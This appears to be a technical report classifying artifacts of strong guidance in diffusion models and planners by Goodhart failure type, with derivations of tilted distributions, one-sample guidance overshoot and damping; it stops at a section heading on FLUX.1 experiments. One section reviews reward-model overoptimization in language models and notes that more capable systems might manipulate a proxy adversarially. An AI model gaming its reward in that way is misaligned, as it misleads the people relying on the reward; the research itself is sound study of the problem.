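# Artifacts of strong guidance in generative models, classified by type of Goodhart failure

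## Guidance and the four types of Goodhart failure

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data, such as captioned photographs or recorded robot movements, and produces new samples that resemble it. Guidance methods change the model's sampling steps so that its outputs match a condition more closely, or rate higher on some measure, than ordinary samples do. The condition can be a class label, a text prompt, a reward function or a target return, which is the total reward a plan should collect. A single number sets the strength of the guidance. Users of image generators raise it because ordinary samples often follow the prompt only loosely. If they raise it far enough, the pictures develop saturated colours, near-identical compositions and unnatural details. Planners that use the same kind of model have a related problem when the target return is higher than any trajectory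 in the training data reached.

Failures like these look like cases of Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers try to use them for control. The law is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Several distinct mechanisms fit this description, and the remedy depends on the mechanism. For example, a better reward model won't fix an artifact caused by a crude sampler.

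### The score and the guidance formulas

Most work on guidance concerns diffusion models. Training takes a data point x, adds Gaussian noise of size σ to get z = x + σε, and teaches a network to estimate the clean x behind z. The ideal estimate, x̂(z), is the average of all the clean data that could have produced z. As Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) set out in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, a classical identity called Tweedie's formula turns this denoiser into the score:

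∇ log p(z) = (x̂(z) − z) / σ²

The score is the gradient of the log-density of the noised data. It has one component per pixel and points towards more probable images. (This report calls the number that a quality metric gives an image a "rating", to avoid confusion with the score.) Sampling starts from pure noise and follows the score while the noise level σ falls to zero.

Bayes' rule shows how to add a condition c. Since p(x|c) is proportional to p(x)p(c|x), the conditional score is the unconditional score plus the gradient of log p(c|x), and a classifier trained on noisy images can supply that second term. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, multiplied it by a constant, which gives classifier guidance:

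guided score = ∇ log p(x) + w ∇ log p(c|x)

In classifier guidance, each denoising step draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Guidance shifts the mean by wΣg, where w is the guidance scale and g is the gradient of the classifier's log p(c|x) at μ. The derivation approximates log p(c|x) as linear around μ, which is reasonable when the steps are small because the gradient then changes little within one step.

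Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got rid of the classifier. They trained one network with the label blanked out on a random share of the examples, so that it learned both a conditional and an unconditional score. (Blanking 10 or 20 per cent worked about equally well, and 50 per cent worked worse.) Classifier-free guidance, or CFG, starts from the unconditional score and extrapolates through the conditional one:

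guided score = ∇ log p(x) + w (∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x))

The bracket is the gradient of an implicit classifier proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), so the two methods coincide when the scores are exact. Learned scores make them coincide only approximately. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two unconstrained network outputs need not be the gradient of any classifier, so the quantity that CFG increases is somewhat idealized.

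Guidance weights start from different values in different papers. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set unguided conditional sampling at w = 1, as do the formulas above. On this scale, w = 0 ignores the condition and anything above 1 is guidance. Ho and Salimans set unguided conditional sampling at 0, so their 0.3 is w = 1.3 and their 4 is w = 5. Dhariwal and Nichol guided two kinds of model, so their scale converts in two ways. A scale of 1 means w = 1 on their unconditional model, but w = 2 on a model that already takes the label as an input, since the label then enters twice.

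Multiplying the gradient of a log-probability by w is the same as raising the probability to the power w. Both methods therefore aim at the tilted distribution:

p_w(x) ∝ p(x) p(c|x)^w

Suppose two images are equally common under ordinary conditional sampling, but the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.45 for the other. At w = 5, the first is 2⁴ = 16 times as common as the second, and at w = 8 it is 128 times as common.

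Reward guidance has the same shape, with an exponential in place of the power:

p_λ(x) ∝ p(x) exp(λ r(x))

Here r is the reward and λ the reward strength. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) divides the reward by a temperature α, so λ = 1/α. Setting r(x) = log p(c|x) and λ = w recovers the distribution for labels. A reward function applies to finished outputs, but guidance has to act on unfinished ones. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) explains that exact guidance requires the gradient of a value function at each noise level. This function is the logarithm of the average of exp(λ r) over all the finished outputs that the current noisy state could still become. Estimating that average by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results, and the approximations that take less compute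 introduce bias.

The tilted distribution is a sensible target because, as Metzer and colleagues prove, no other distribution at the same KL divergence from ordinary conditional sampling gives the condition a higher average log-probability. (KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another.) Metzer and colleagues also show that at weight w, raising this average by one more unit adds w − 1 units of divergence, so each further gain requires more divergence than the last. The theorem applies at a single noise level and assumes exact denoisers. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) showed that neither DDPM nor DDIM, the two common samplers, produces the tilted distribution under CFG.

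### The four types

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine a regulator who wants to raise a goal G but can act only on a proxy M, and so admits only states of the world in which M passes some threshold. They add that a probabilistic preference for some states is also selection pressure. Tilting a distribution is one such preference.

Regressional Goodhart has the simplest model, M = G + noise, where the noise is normally distributed. Selecting for a large M selects partly for G and partly for noise, so G comes out lower than M suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of a basketball team drafted on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the team will disappoint anyone who expects the trend to hold at full strength. A Bayesian estimate that accounts for the noise corrects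 this expectation but doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice of players. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental type because it occurs with any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves the system into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. It takes two forms. In the first, model insufficiency, M = G(s) + G′(s), where the error G′ is small in the region where the measure was fitted and large elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a curve fitted as a low-degree polynomial because the higher terms barely matter over the observed range. The true relation is the same everywhere and only the approximation fails, so data from a wider range would in principle fix it. In the second form, change of regime, the relation itself changes: G = M + x while M is at or below a threshold a, and G = M + y above it. An example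 is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. *Embedded Agency* compares the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart to the step from interpolation to extrapolation, and warns that weak optimization may give no sign of the problem.

Regressional and extremal effects require only selection among states. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, an act that changes the metric M by a route that does not pass through the goal G. For example, carrying an umbrella does not make it rain, although the two are correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish interventions on a shared cause of the metric and goal, on an intermediate link between them, and on the metric itself, as when a teacher changes the grades.

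*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a simulation. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality and the length of a response, while human preference depends on quality alone. A reward model given length and a noisy measure of quality learns a positive weight on length. Padding a response without changing its content then raises its reward in proportion to the padding but does not affect human preference. Selecting long responses from a natural pool would work better, since longer responses there are better on average. This agrees with Manheim and Garrabrant's point that a regulator who misreads the causal structure but only selects gets worse regressional or extremal effects, and no causal ones.

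Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's proxy is the regulator's goal plus another term, X, and the agent, knowing this, selects for the product of X and its own goal. If X is normally distributed, this product can be uncorrelated with the agent's goal across all states. But the regulator's selection leaves mostly states with a large X, and among those, states with a large product also score high on the agent's goal. Adversarial Goodhart can also arise through incentives, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them.

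An ordinary image sampler contains no such agent. The word "adversarial" causes confusion here because in machine learning an adversarial input is one computed to confuse a classifier, whether or not anyone benefits. In this sense, the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls the classifier term in guidance the "adversarial gradient", and Ho and Salimans remark that one can interpret classifier guidance as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. *Embedded Agency* says a second agent could arise unintentionally, since a search through a rich enough space may find elements that themselves carry out adversarial strategies. It also proposes a rough order in which the types appear as optimization grows stronger (regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial), but offers no measurements to support it. Guidance is convenient for making such measurements because the weight can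 increase in small steps while everything else stays fixed.

### Proxy and goal in an image generator and in a planner

The proxy in an image generator is whatever the guide computes, which may be the log-probability of a classifier, the implicit classifier inside CFG, or the output of a reward model. The goal is the picture, or the set of pictures, that the user wants. Dhariwal and Nichol found a gap between the two at a low guidance weight. With an unconditional model and a weight of 1, their classifier assigned the intended classes a probability of around 50 per cent, but on inspection the images did not show those classes. Raising the weight to 10 increased the probability to nearly 100 per cent, and the images then matched the classes.

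Stronger guidance can therefore improve both the proxy and the goal up to a point, and a gap between them does not prove that guidance is too strong. The same experiments also show that results can differ greatly from theory. In principle, an unconditional model with a guidance weight of 1 should sample the same distribution as a conditional model without guidance. But the guided unconditional model scored 33.0 on FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, while the conditional model scored 10.9 (lower is better).

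The goal is easier to define in planning. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner et al., 2022) trains a diffusion model on whole trajectories of states and actions and guides it with the gradient of a learned estimate of return. The system carries out the first action of the sampled plan and then plans again. The proxy is the estimated return, and the goal is the actual return from the environment. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) adds a second learned proxy to the guide, the log-probability of each step under a learned model of the environment, so that the sampler favours plans that are feasible as well as high in return. CFG planners condition on a label instead. The variant described in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) rescales the returns in the training data and then samples plans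 conditioned on a return of 1.

People who generate images mostly don't state their goal. One reason is that "We don't know what we want", which is how *Embedded Agency* explains the Goodhart problem in general. If we could write the goal down, we wouldn't need a proxy. Another reason is that users want different things. Samples that all look alike are fine for someone who needs one good picture of a malamute, but a serious problem for someone building a training set. Ho and Salimans note that any method that trades diversity for fidelity raises the question of whether the loss is acceptable, but they leave it open. In practice people choose the guidance weight by trial and error, as Metzer and colleagues observe, so the goal depends on the judgment of whoever is looking at the samples. Any classification of artifacts has to state which goal it assumes, because the tilted distribution narrows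 by design, and the narrowing is a failure only relative to a stated goal.

### Questions for classifying an artifact

Most of the classification depends on four questions. Would an exact sampler of the tilted distribution show the artifact? Is the artifact inside the support, the region that contains the training data? Did selection raise the proxy, or did an intervention? Does another agent benefit from the artifact?

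| Finding | Classification |
|---|---|
| An exact sampler would not show the artifact, and the proxy did not rise with it | Sampler error, no Goodhart effect |
| An exact sampler would show it, and it lies inside the support | Regressional |
| The output, or a noisy step on the way to it, lies outside the support | Extremal |
| Guidance shows it, but picking from unguided samples with equally high proxy values does not | Causal |
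| An agent with its own goal arranged the gap between proxy and goal, and gains by it | Adversarial |

Nobody has an exact sampler for a large image model, so checking whether the exact tilted distribution contains an artifact usually requires an approximation. In toy problems, one can compute the distribution directly. For real models, one can draw many ordinary conditional samples and reweight each by p(c|x)^(w−1), although when w is large a few samples carry nearly all the weight. Metzer and colleagues instead run Langevin dynamics, a slow sampling procedure, at each noise level separately. If the exact distribution lacks the artifact, the sampler produced it. The artifact is still a Goodhart effect if the sampler's deviation from its target raises the proxy at the goal's expense, but if the deviation doesn't raise the proxy, it is a numerical error.

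Even exact sampling can produce outputs outside the region the data cover. Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution and the reward is r(x) = x. The tilted distribution is then a normal distribution with the same width, centred at λ. At λ = 1 the typical output is common in the data, but at λ = 5 only about one data point in 3.5 million lies as far out as the typical output, so a network has to extrapolate there. The same problem can arise at intermediate steps, because denoisers and classifiers train on noised versions of real images. A strongly guided, half-finished image may resemble none of these, even if the finished image looks ordinary.

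Whether guidance counts as selection or intervention depends on how closely the sampler follows its target. An exact tilt is selection, because it only changes how often each output appears, and the unguided model could have produced every one of those outputs. A guidance step that misses the target intervenes by editing the image directly, and the edit may raise the proxy in a way that never occurs in ordinary images. Selecting among unguided samples gives a clean comparison, but only at moderate guidance weights, because selection rarely reaches the proxy values that strong guidance does. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* tests a method of this kind, which draws multiple unguided plans and selects among them. Carrying out a plan, however, is an intervention in the world even when selection alone produced the plan.

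Most guided images involve no other agent. One would be involved if, for example, a company planted pictures in a public training set so that a popular prompt produced images of its product. Several rows of the table can apply at once, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that the types often occur together.

### The sorting of reward-model failures by Gao and colleagues

Language models supply a precedent for this exercise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, networks that learn from comparisons which of two answers people prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters trained on the labels and served as proxies. The team then optimized GPT-3-series models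 against a proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward R followed two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so with α fixed, halving β doubles the distance at which the gold reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues guessed the curve's formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results of runs with n up to 60,000.

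"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes α to regressional Goodhart. If the gold reward and the proxy's error are independent and normal, each unit gained on the proxy brings on average Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)) units of gold reward, or half a unit when the variances are equal. That fraction is never negative, so under these assumptions regressional Goodhart can slow the rise in gold reward but not reverse it. The paper attributes the downturn, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to favour length without limit, even where more words no longer help. β shrank smoothly as the proxies grew, which the paper interprets as growing robustness. It expects causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in its experiments, and it expects adversarial Goodhart to be absent because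 the models were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy.

The α half of this sorting is derived, but the β half is a judgement. No experiment in Gao and colleagues' paper separates extremal Goodhart from other causes of a downturn, and they grant that noise of a different shape could also produce one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows how by keeping the model M = G + ξ and varying only the distribution of the error ξ. Normal errors give a very weak Goodhart effect. Errors with a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal give a strong one, in which M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M. A fall in the goal therefore doesn't prove that the outputs have left the support, so that has to be checked separately.

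The paper's causal category is also looser than Manheim and Garrabrant's. Its example is again answer length, now correlated with quality through a common cause, but best-of-n sampling only selects among generated answers. Under the stricter definition, best-of-n could not show causal Goodhart, so the resemblance to regressional Goodhart is expected. Reinforcement learning is a harder case because it changes the process that generates the answers, and guidance is closer to it in that respect than to best-of-n. The paper's conclusion about the adversarial type applied to the models of 2022, and the paper warned that its curves might break down for systems capable of adversarial strategies.

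### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post about an earlier version of the scheme, argues that regressional Goodhart is not a form of Goodhart's law. If a proxy is imperfect but the goal rises steadily with it, optimizing the proxy leaves it as good a measure as before, so no regularity collapses. The post argues that including this case would reduce the law to the claim that people who optimize an imperfect proxy often fall short, which hardly needs a name. It would reserve the term for losses beyond the error that any imperfect correlation implies.

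Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what was originally discussed. Heavy-tailed errors give a better defence of the regressional type, since with them the bare regressional model does produce a collapse. Whether the type is harmless therefore depends on the tail of the error, which people seldom know in advance. Even when it is harmless, regressional Goodhart is useful for studying guidance because it gives a baseline for how large a shortfall to expect when nothing unusual has happened. Any disappointing sample can look like a breakdown without that baseline.

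The post also criticizes "adversarial" as too broad, and objects that it is defined in terms of agents while the other types are defined by statistics, which makes it hard to show that the list is complete or free of overlap. Its author came to accept the mixed vocabulary as the best anyone could do, and suggested dividing the adversarial type by how an incentive goes wrong: a reward whose maximum is in the wrong place, a reward whose local slope misleads, or an agent that corrupts the information its principal receives. Manheim replied in the comments that the 2018 paper had already called this type less clear than the rest, and that failures among several agents are fundamentally single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

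Later papers draw the line in other places. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) separates a "Goodhart regime", in which an agent shifts its effort towards what a fixed evaluation measures, from a "Campbell regime", in which it makes its outputs harder to evaluate. Its claims about the second regime are conjectures. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) uses the four types to distinguish benign drift of a proxy from optimization that seeks the gap between the proxy and the goal. That reading fits guidance badly, because a sampler that follows a gradient climbs towards anything that raises the proxy, including the proxy's mistakes. It therefore seeks the gap mechanically, though nobody stands to gain. If seeking the gap were enough, every failure of strong gradient guidance would count as adversarial. Requiring a second agent with its own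 goal keeps the category small enough to be useful.

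## Exact guidance by an imperfect reward, and how practical guidance overshoots it

If a sampler drew exactly from the tilted distribution, using a reward that measures the user's goal with some error, any failure in its outputs would come from the reward alone. A short calculation for this case gives a baseline for judging the guidance used in practice.

### The regressional baseline

Let the proxy be M = G + X, where the goal G and the error X are independent normal variables with mean zero. G has variance 1 and X has variance s². Reward guidance of strength λ multiplies the probability of each output by exp(λM), up to a constant. Since exp(λM) = exp(λG) exp(λX), the factor splits in two, and G and X stay independent after the tilt. For G, completing the square gives

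exp(−g²/2) · exp(λg) = exp(−(g − λ)²/2) · exp(λ²/2)

The last factor does not depend on g, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The result is a normal distribution with mean λ and the same variance as before. The same calculation gives X a mean of λs² and leaves its variance at s². On average, the proxy therefore rises by λ(1 + s²) and the goal by λ.

With s² = 1 and λ = 2, the proxy gains 4 and the goal gains 2, so anyone who relies on the proxy will expect twice the actual improvement. The goal's share of the gain, 1/(1 + s²), is the fraction that Gao and colleagues derived for regressional Goodhart. But in this model, increasing λ always raises the goal and never reduces the diversity of the outputs. If strong guidance lowers quality or diversity in practice, something else must be the cause.

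The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the original is λ²(1 + s²)/2, or 4 nats in the example. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) With a perfect proxy, the same divergence would raise the goal by 2.83, so the proxy's error reduces the gain by 0.83. Best-of-n sampling does almost as well as the exact tilt here. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 nats for n = 16. The best of 16 draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the proxy's mean, which raises the goal by 1.25. The exact tilt raises it by 1.35 for the same divergence.

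People usually learn a reward from a limited number of comparisons, which adds a second limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which the goal varies normally across possible answers with standard deviation σ. They prove that N comparisons and a divergence of K can raise the goal by at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pN)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, σ√(2K), is exactly what the tilt gains with a perfect proxy. The second exists because comparisons carry no information about answers that never appeared in them. If pN is 300, this ceiling is 3.6 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.2. In experiments on language models, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, the law explained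 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Once K passes log(pN), further optimization is mostly wasted. It does no harm in the construction that Aouad and colleagues use to show that the ceiling is nearly reachable.

The independence assumption matters less when the variables are jointly normal. Under any exponential tilt, the mean of G changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance of G and M among the outputs at that λ. Tilting jointly normal variables doesn't change their covariances, so this rate is constant. If the proxy correlates positively with the goal in ordinary samples, increasing λ therefore always raises the mean of G.

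Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reach a similar conclusion for selection that keeps only outputs with M above a threshold. If G and X are normal and correlated, and G has the larger variance, the goal rises without limit as the threshold rises. They call this case "benign" because the goal keeps improving even though the correlation between M and G among the remaining outputs falls to zero. The correlation falls because the threshold leaves only a narrow range of M. An exponential tilt does not reduce the correlation in this way.

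### Errors with heavy tails

Large values are much more common under a power law than under a normal distribution. In one case from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, the goal is uniform between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law with a standard deviation only 1/256 as large as the goal's. As selection keeps a smaller top fraction of M, the average goal first rises, then drops sharply and ends at 1/2, its value without any selection.

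This happens because, under this power law with exponent 3.5, errors that exceed a value x average 5/3 of x, however large x is. Only outputs with an enormous error pass an extreme threshold, and the goal has almost no influence on which ones do. Outputs with a low goal need a slightly larger error to pass, and on average their error exceeds the requirement by a larger amount. Among the outputs that pass, a higher M therefore goes with a lower G. An exponentially distributed error is the borderline case, in which the goal levels off.

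The paper derives a rough rule from this. If the error follows a power law, it can be counterproductive to select a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between M and G. For ρ = 0.99 that fraction is 14 per cent, roughly equivalent to best-of-7. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The danger disappears if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, because extreme values of M then mostly reflect extreme values of G.

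A cutoff is more like best-of-n than like guidance, which uses an exponential tilt and behaves differently. If the error is independent of the goal, exp(λM) still splits into one factor for the goal and one for the error, so the covariance of G and M equals the variance of G, which is never negative. The mean of G therefore cannot fall as λ rises, whatever the tail of the error.

The tilt also fails when the reward's error X has a heavy tail, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines as one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The average of exp(λX) is then infinite for every positive λ, so no tilted distribution exists. Rewards computed from pixels are bounded, so a tilted distribution does exist for them, but if their errors are close to heavy-tailed, nearly all of its divergence from the original distribution comes from raising the error.

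Kwa and colleagues prove that a heavy-tailed reward can have an arbitrarily high average at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising the total probability of rewards above 1,000 to one in a thousand increases the average by about 1.5, with a divergence of 0.013 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in a million gives the same increase with a divergence of 0.00003 nats. If these extreme rewards are due to error, the higher average does nothing to advance the goal. Limiting KL divergence, a common safeguard against over-optimization, therefore gives no protection here.

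To test whether reward models have such errors, Kwa and colleagues used an open reward model to score 16,000 texts from a chat model, and found that the rewards looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that a version of the chat model producing it 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the original by 13 nats. That version's average reward would be only about 0.02 higher.

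If errors in reward models are light-tailed and independent of the goal, the goal should keep rising, but Gao and colleagues found that it falls. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the goal. In their example, the goal is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the goal lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Neither has a heavy tail, and the error averages zero at every value of the goal. But nearly all of the very highest proxy values come from outputs with a mediocre goal value and a large positive error. At λ = 2, the tilt raises the average goal to only about 0.5, whereas it would reach 2 if the error were independent. No λ raises the average above 1.

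In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors are most likely where the goal is low. As the threshold rises, the average goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. With a tail exponent of 4, each doubling of the threshold divides the average goal by eight. When errors are independent, a lighter tail makes selection less harmful, so the tail alone does not determine how much harm selection will do.

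When the error depends on the goal in this way, the proxy and goal are related differently among extreme outputs than among ordinary ones, which is extremal Goodhart. For an exact sampler, the two kinds of error therefore have fairly distinct effects. An independent error makes the goal fall short of the proxy, and only a dependent error can make the goal decline as λ rises.

### Why practical guidance relies on estimates

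Few guided models come close to sampling the tilted distribution. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) ask how much this gap contributes to reward hacking, where outputs over-optimize the reward and resemble what the model learned less closely. Earlier researchers attributed reward hacking to the complexity of neural reward functions or to biases from training. Dandapanthula and Boffi find it even when the data are normally distributed and the reward is a simple quadratic, so a complex reward is not necessary for it.

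They analyse flow models, which are close relatives of diffusion models and carry a sample from pure noise at time t = 0 to a finished output at t = 1. At an unfinished state x, exact guidance follows the gradient of the value function described earlier. This is log h, where X₁ is a finished output and

h(x, t) = average of exp(λ r(X₁)) over the outputs that could follow from x

For an image model, drawing a single X₁ requires another network run, starting from the unfinished image. A gradient-based method must then differentiate the reward back through that run, and repeat all of this at every guided step. To save time, people average over a small number k of draws, sometimes only one.

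The average over k draws is an unbiased estimate of h, but its logarithm is a biased estimate of log h, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. When k = 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the guidance follows the gradient of the expected reward, multiplied by λ. Exact guidance instead follows the gradient of the logarithm of the expected exponential, which gives more weight to the outcomes with the highest reward. Smaller steps average out the random noise in the estimates but leave the bias unchanged.

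For a linear reward on normal data, the two gradients are equal. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) notes that this kind of estimate is unbiased in that case. The proxy in the regressional baseline is linear, so one-sample guidance would reproduce the baseline exactly. An overshoot requires a curved reward, such as one with a peak.

### The overshoot in closed form

Take normal data with variance σ² in each direction and the reward r(x) = −‖x − a‖², which is highest at the point a. Under the exact tilt, everything depends on the product v = λσ². The mean moves a fraction 2v/(1 + 2v) of the way from the centre of the data to the peak, and the outputs keep a fraction 1/(1 + 2v) of their variance. For one-sample guidance, Dandapanthula and Boffi obtain

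fraction of the way to the peak = √(πv) · e^(−v) · erfi(√v)

fraction of variance kept = e^(−2v)

where erfi is the imaginary error function, a standard integral of exp(t²). The two methods compare as follows.

| λσ² | Exact tilt: distance moved | One sample: distance moved | Exact tilt: variance kept | One sample: variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
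| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

At low strength, the exact tilt and one-sample guidance barely differ. When λσ² is 1, the exact tilt moves the mean two thirds of the way to the peak and keeps a third of the variance, while one-sample guidance moves the mean 1.08 times the distance to the peak and keeps only 0.14 of the variance. Under one-sample guidance, the mean first passes the peak when λσ² is about 0.85. It overshoots most when λσ² is around 2.25, moving about 1.28 times the distance to the peak, and the overshoot then shrinks slowly as λσ² increases.

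Unlike in the regressional baseline, the exact tilt also narrows the outputs in this example. A reward with a peak favours outputs near one point, so a user who chooses such a reward is asking for some loss of variance. The estimate causes only the further drop in variance, from 0.33 to 0.14.

One-sample guidance is not equivalent to an exact tilt with a larger λ. An exact tilt would need a λσ² of about 3.2 to reduce the variance to 0.14 of its original value, and no λ would move its mean past the peak. Lowering λ also does not fix one-sample guidance. At a λσ² of about 0.45, its mean moves the correct two thirds of the way to the peak, but the outputs keep 0.41 of the original variance instead of 0.33.

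The overshoot raises the average reward. When λ and σ² are both 1 and the reward peaks two standard deviations from the centre of the data, the average reward is −5 without guidance, −0.78 under the exact tilt and −0.16 under one-sample guidance. The divergence rises from 1.1 nats under the exact tilt to 2.9 nats under one-sample guidance. The exact tilt maximizes the average reward minus the divergence divided by λ. At λ = 1, each extra nat must therefore add more than one unit of reward to improve this objective, but one-sample guidance adds only 0.62 units for 1.78 extra nats.

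Early in sampling, many finished outputs are still possible. Some of them already lie near the peak and dominate the average of exp(λr), so moving the unfinished state changes that average only a little, and exact guidance is weak at first. One-sample guidance doesn't take this average, and in the Gaussian case its push is too strong by a factor of exactly 1 + 2λτ², where τ² is the variance of the outputs that are still possible. The factor falls to 1 as the sample nears completion, but by then the early pushes have already moved the sample too far. If the reward curved upwards, one-sample guidance would push too weakly instead.

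### More samples and a damping schedule

Drawing more samples per step reduces the error, but slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using k samples can move the final outputs away from those of one-sample guidance by at most a constant times √(log k). Doubling this limit requires raising k to the fourth power, such as from 8 to 4,096. The best of k draws from a normal distribution lies only about √(2 log k) standard deviations from the mean, so a modest number of draws will miss the rare outputs that dominate the exact average. The error in the one-sample push grows in proportion to the distance from the peak, but the correction from extra samples stays bounded, so extra samples help least far from the peak.

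A better remedy follows directly from the factor 1 + 2λτ². Since the push is too strong by a known amount, one can divide by it:

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λτ²), with τ² = σ²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²σ²)

With λ and σ² both equal to 1, the damped strength starts at a third of λ, reaches half of λ at t = 1/2, and ends at the full value. For normal data with equal variance in all directions, damping recovers the exact tilt from a single sample without extra computation. In tests on mixtures of two normal distributions, it corrected the collapse better than eight samples per step did, with an eighth of the computation. It also helped when the components had unequal weights or slanted shapes, but it only partly corrected the problem when the reward had two peaks.

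The noise schedule also affects the result. The closed forms assume a "memoryless" schedule, under which the starting noise has no influence on the finished output. Such a schedule needs unlimited noise at the very start, so in practice people use others. With these, the mean moves too little and the outputs vary too much. This opposite bias cancels part of the overshoot, but Dandapanthula and Boffi show that no non-memoryless schedule gives the exact tilt, even with exact guidance terms.

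Damping also depends on the form of the estimate. A related method, flow map reward guidance, follows a single deterministic prediction of the finished output. In the normal example, it never moves the mean past the peak, but it shrinks the variance far more, to 0.002 times its original value when λ and σ² are both 1. Adjusting λ over time cannot correct this shrinkage.

### Distant modes and best-of-n

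Real data form clusters, or modes, and the best outputs may lie in a different mode from the one a sample is heading towards. Exact guidance can pull a sample into a distant mode if the reward there is high enough. One-sample guidance mostly can't do this, because a draw from an unfinished state usually lands in the nearest mode, and the reward's slope there contains no information about other modes.

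Dandapanthula and Boffi prove an extreme version of this. The data have two equal modes, one on each side of zero, and the reward is lower by R for negative outputs. The exact tilt puts a share 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) of its outputs in the better mode, which is 0.993 when λR = 5. Guidance using any finite number of samples leaves the share at exactly one half, because the reward is flat on both sides of the jump and its gradient there is zero. Best-of-n raises the share to 1 − 2^(−n). In their simulations with λR = 5, one run chose the better mode 50 per cent of the time, the best of two runs 74 per cent, the best of four 93 per cent and the best of eight 99.6 per cent.

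Best-of-n isn't designed to sample from the tilted distribution either, and it overshoots when the number of runs is too large for the strength of the reward. If λR were only 1, for example, the exact share would be 0.73, but best-of-4 would give 0.94.

The proof relies on the flat reward. With a smooth reward in the same setting, one-sample guidance did shift samples towards the better mode. Takakura and colleagues follow the gradient of the expected reward, as one-sample guidance does on average, but they estimate it from the reward's values without differentiating the reward. On a similar problem with a step reward, their method chose the correct mode, but it reproduced the shape of the exact tilt only after they added a term that pulls samples back towards the original distribution. So the failure to choose modes comes from estimates that use only the reward's local slope.

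A checkerboard test shows how the two problems can hide each other. The data fill 18 squares, and the reward is a smooth bump near one point. The total variance of the outputs was 0.46 under the exact tilt, 1.93 under one-sample guidance and 1.40 with eight samples per step. Guidance left many outputs in low-reward squares, which made the total variance too high. Judged by total variance alone, guidance would seem too weak, even though it can be much too strong within a single mode.

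### Experiments with FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested guidance on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. In the overshoot tests, they used three rewards, generated four images per condition, and reported the results by describing the images.

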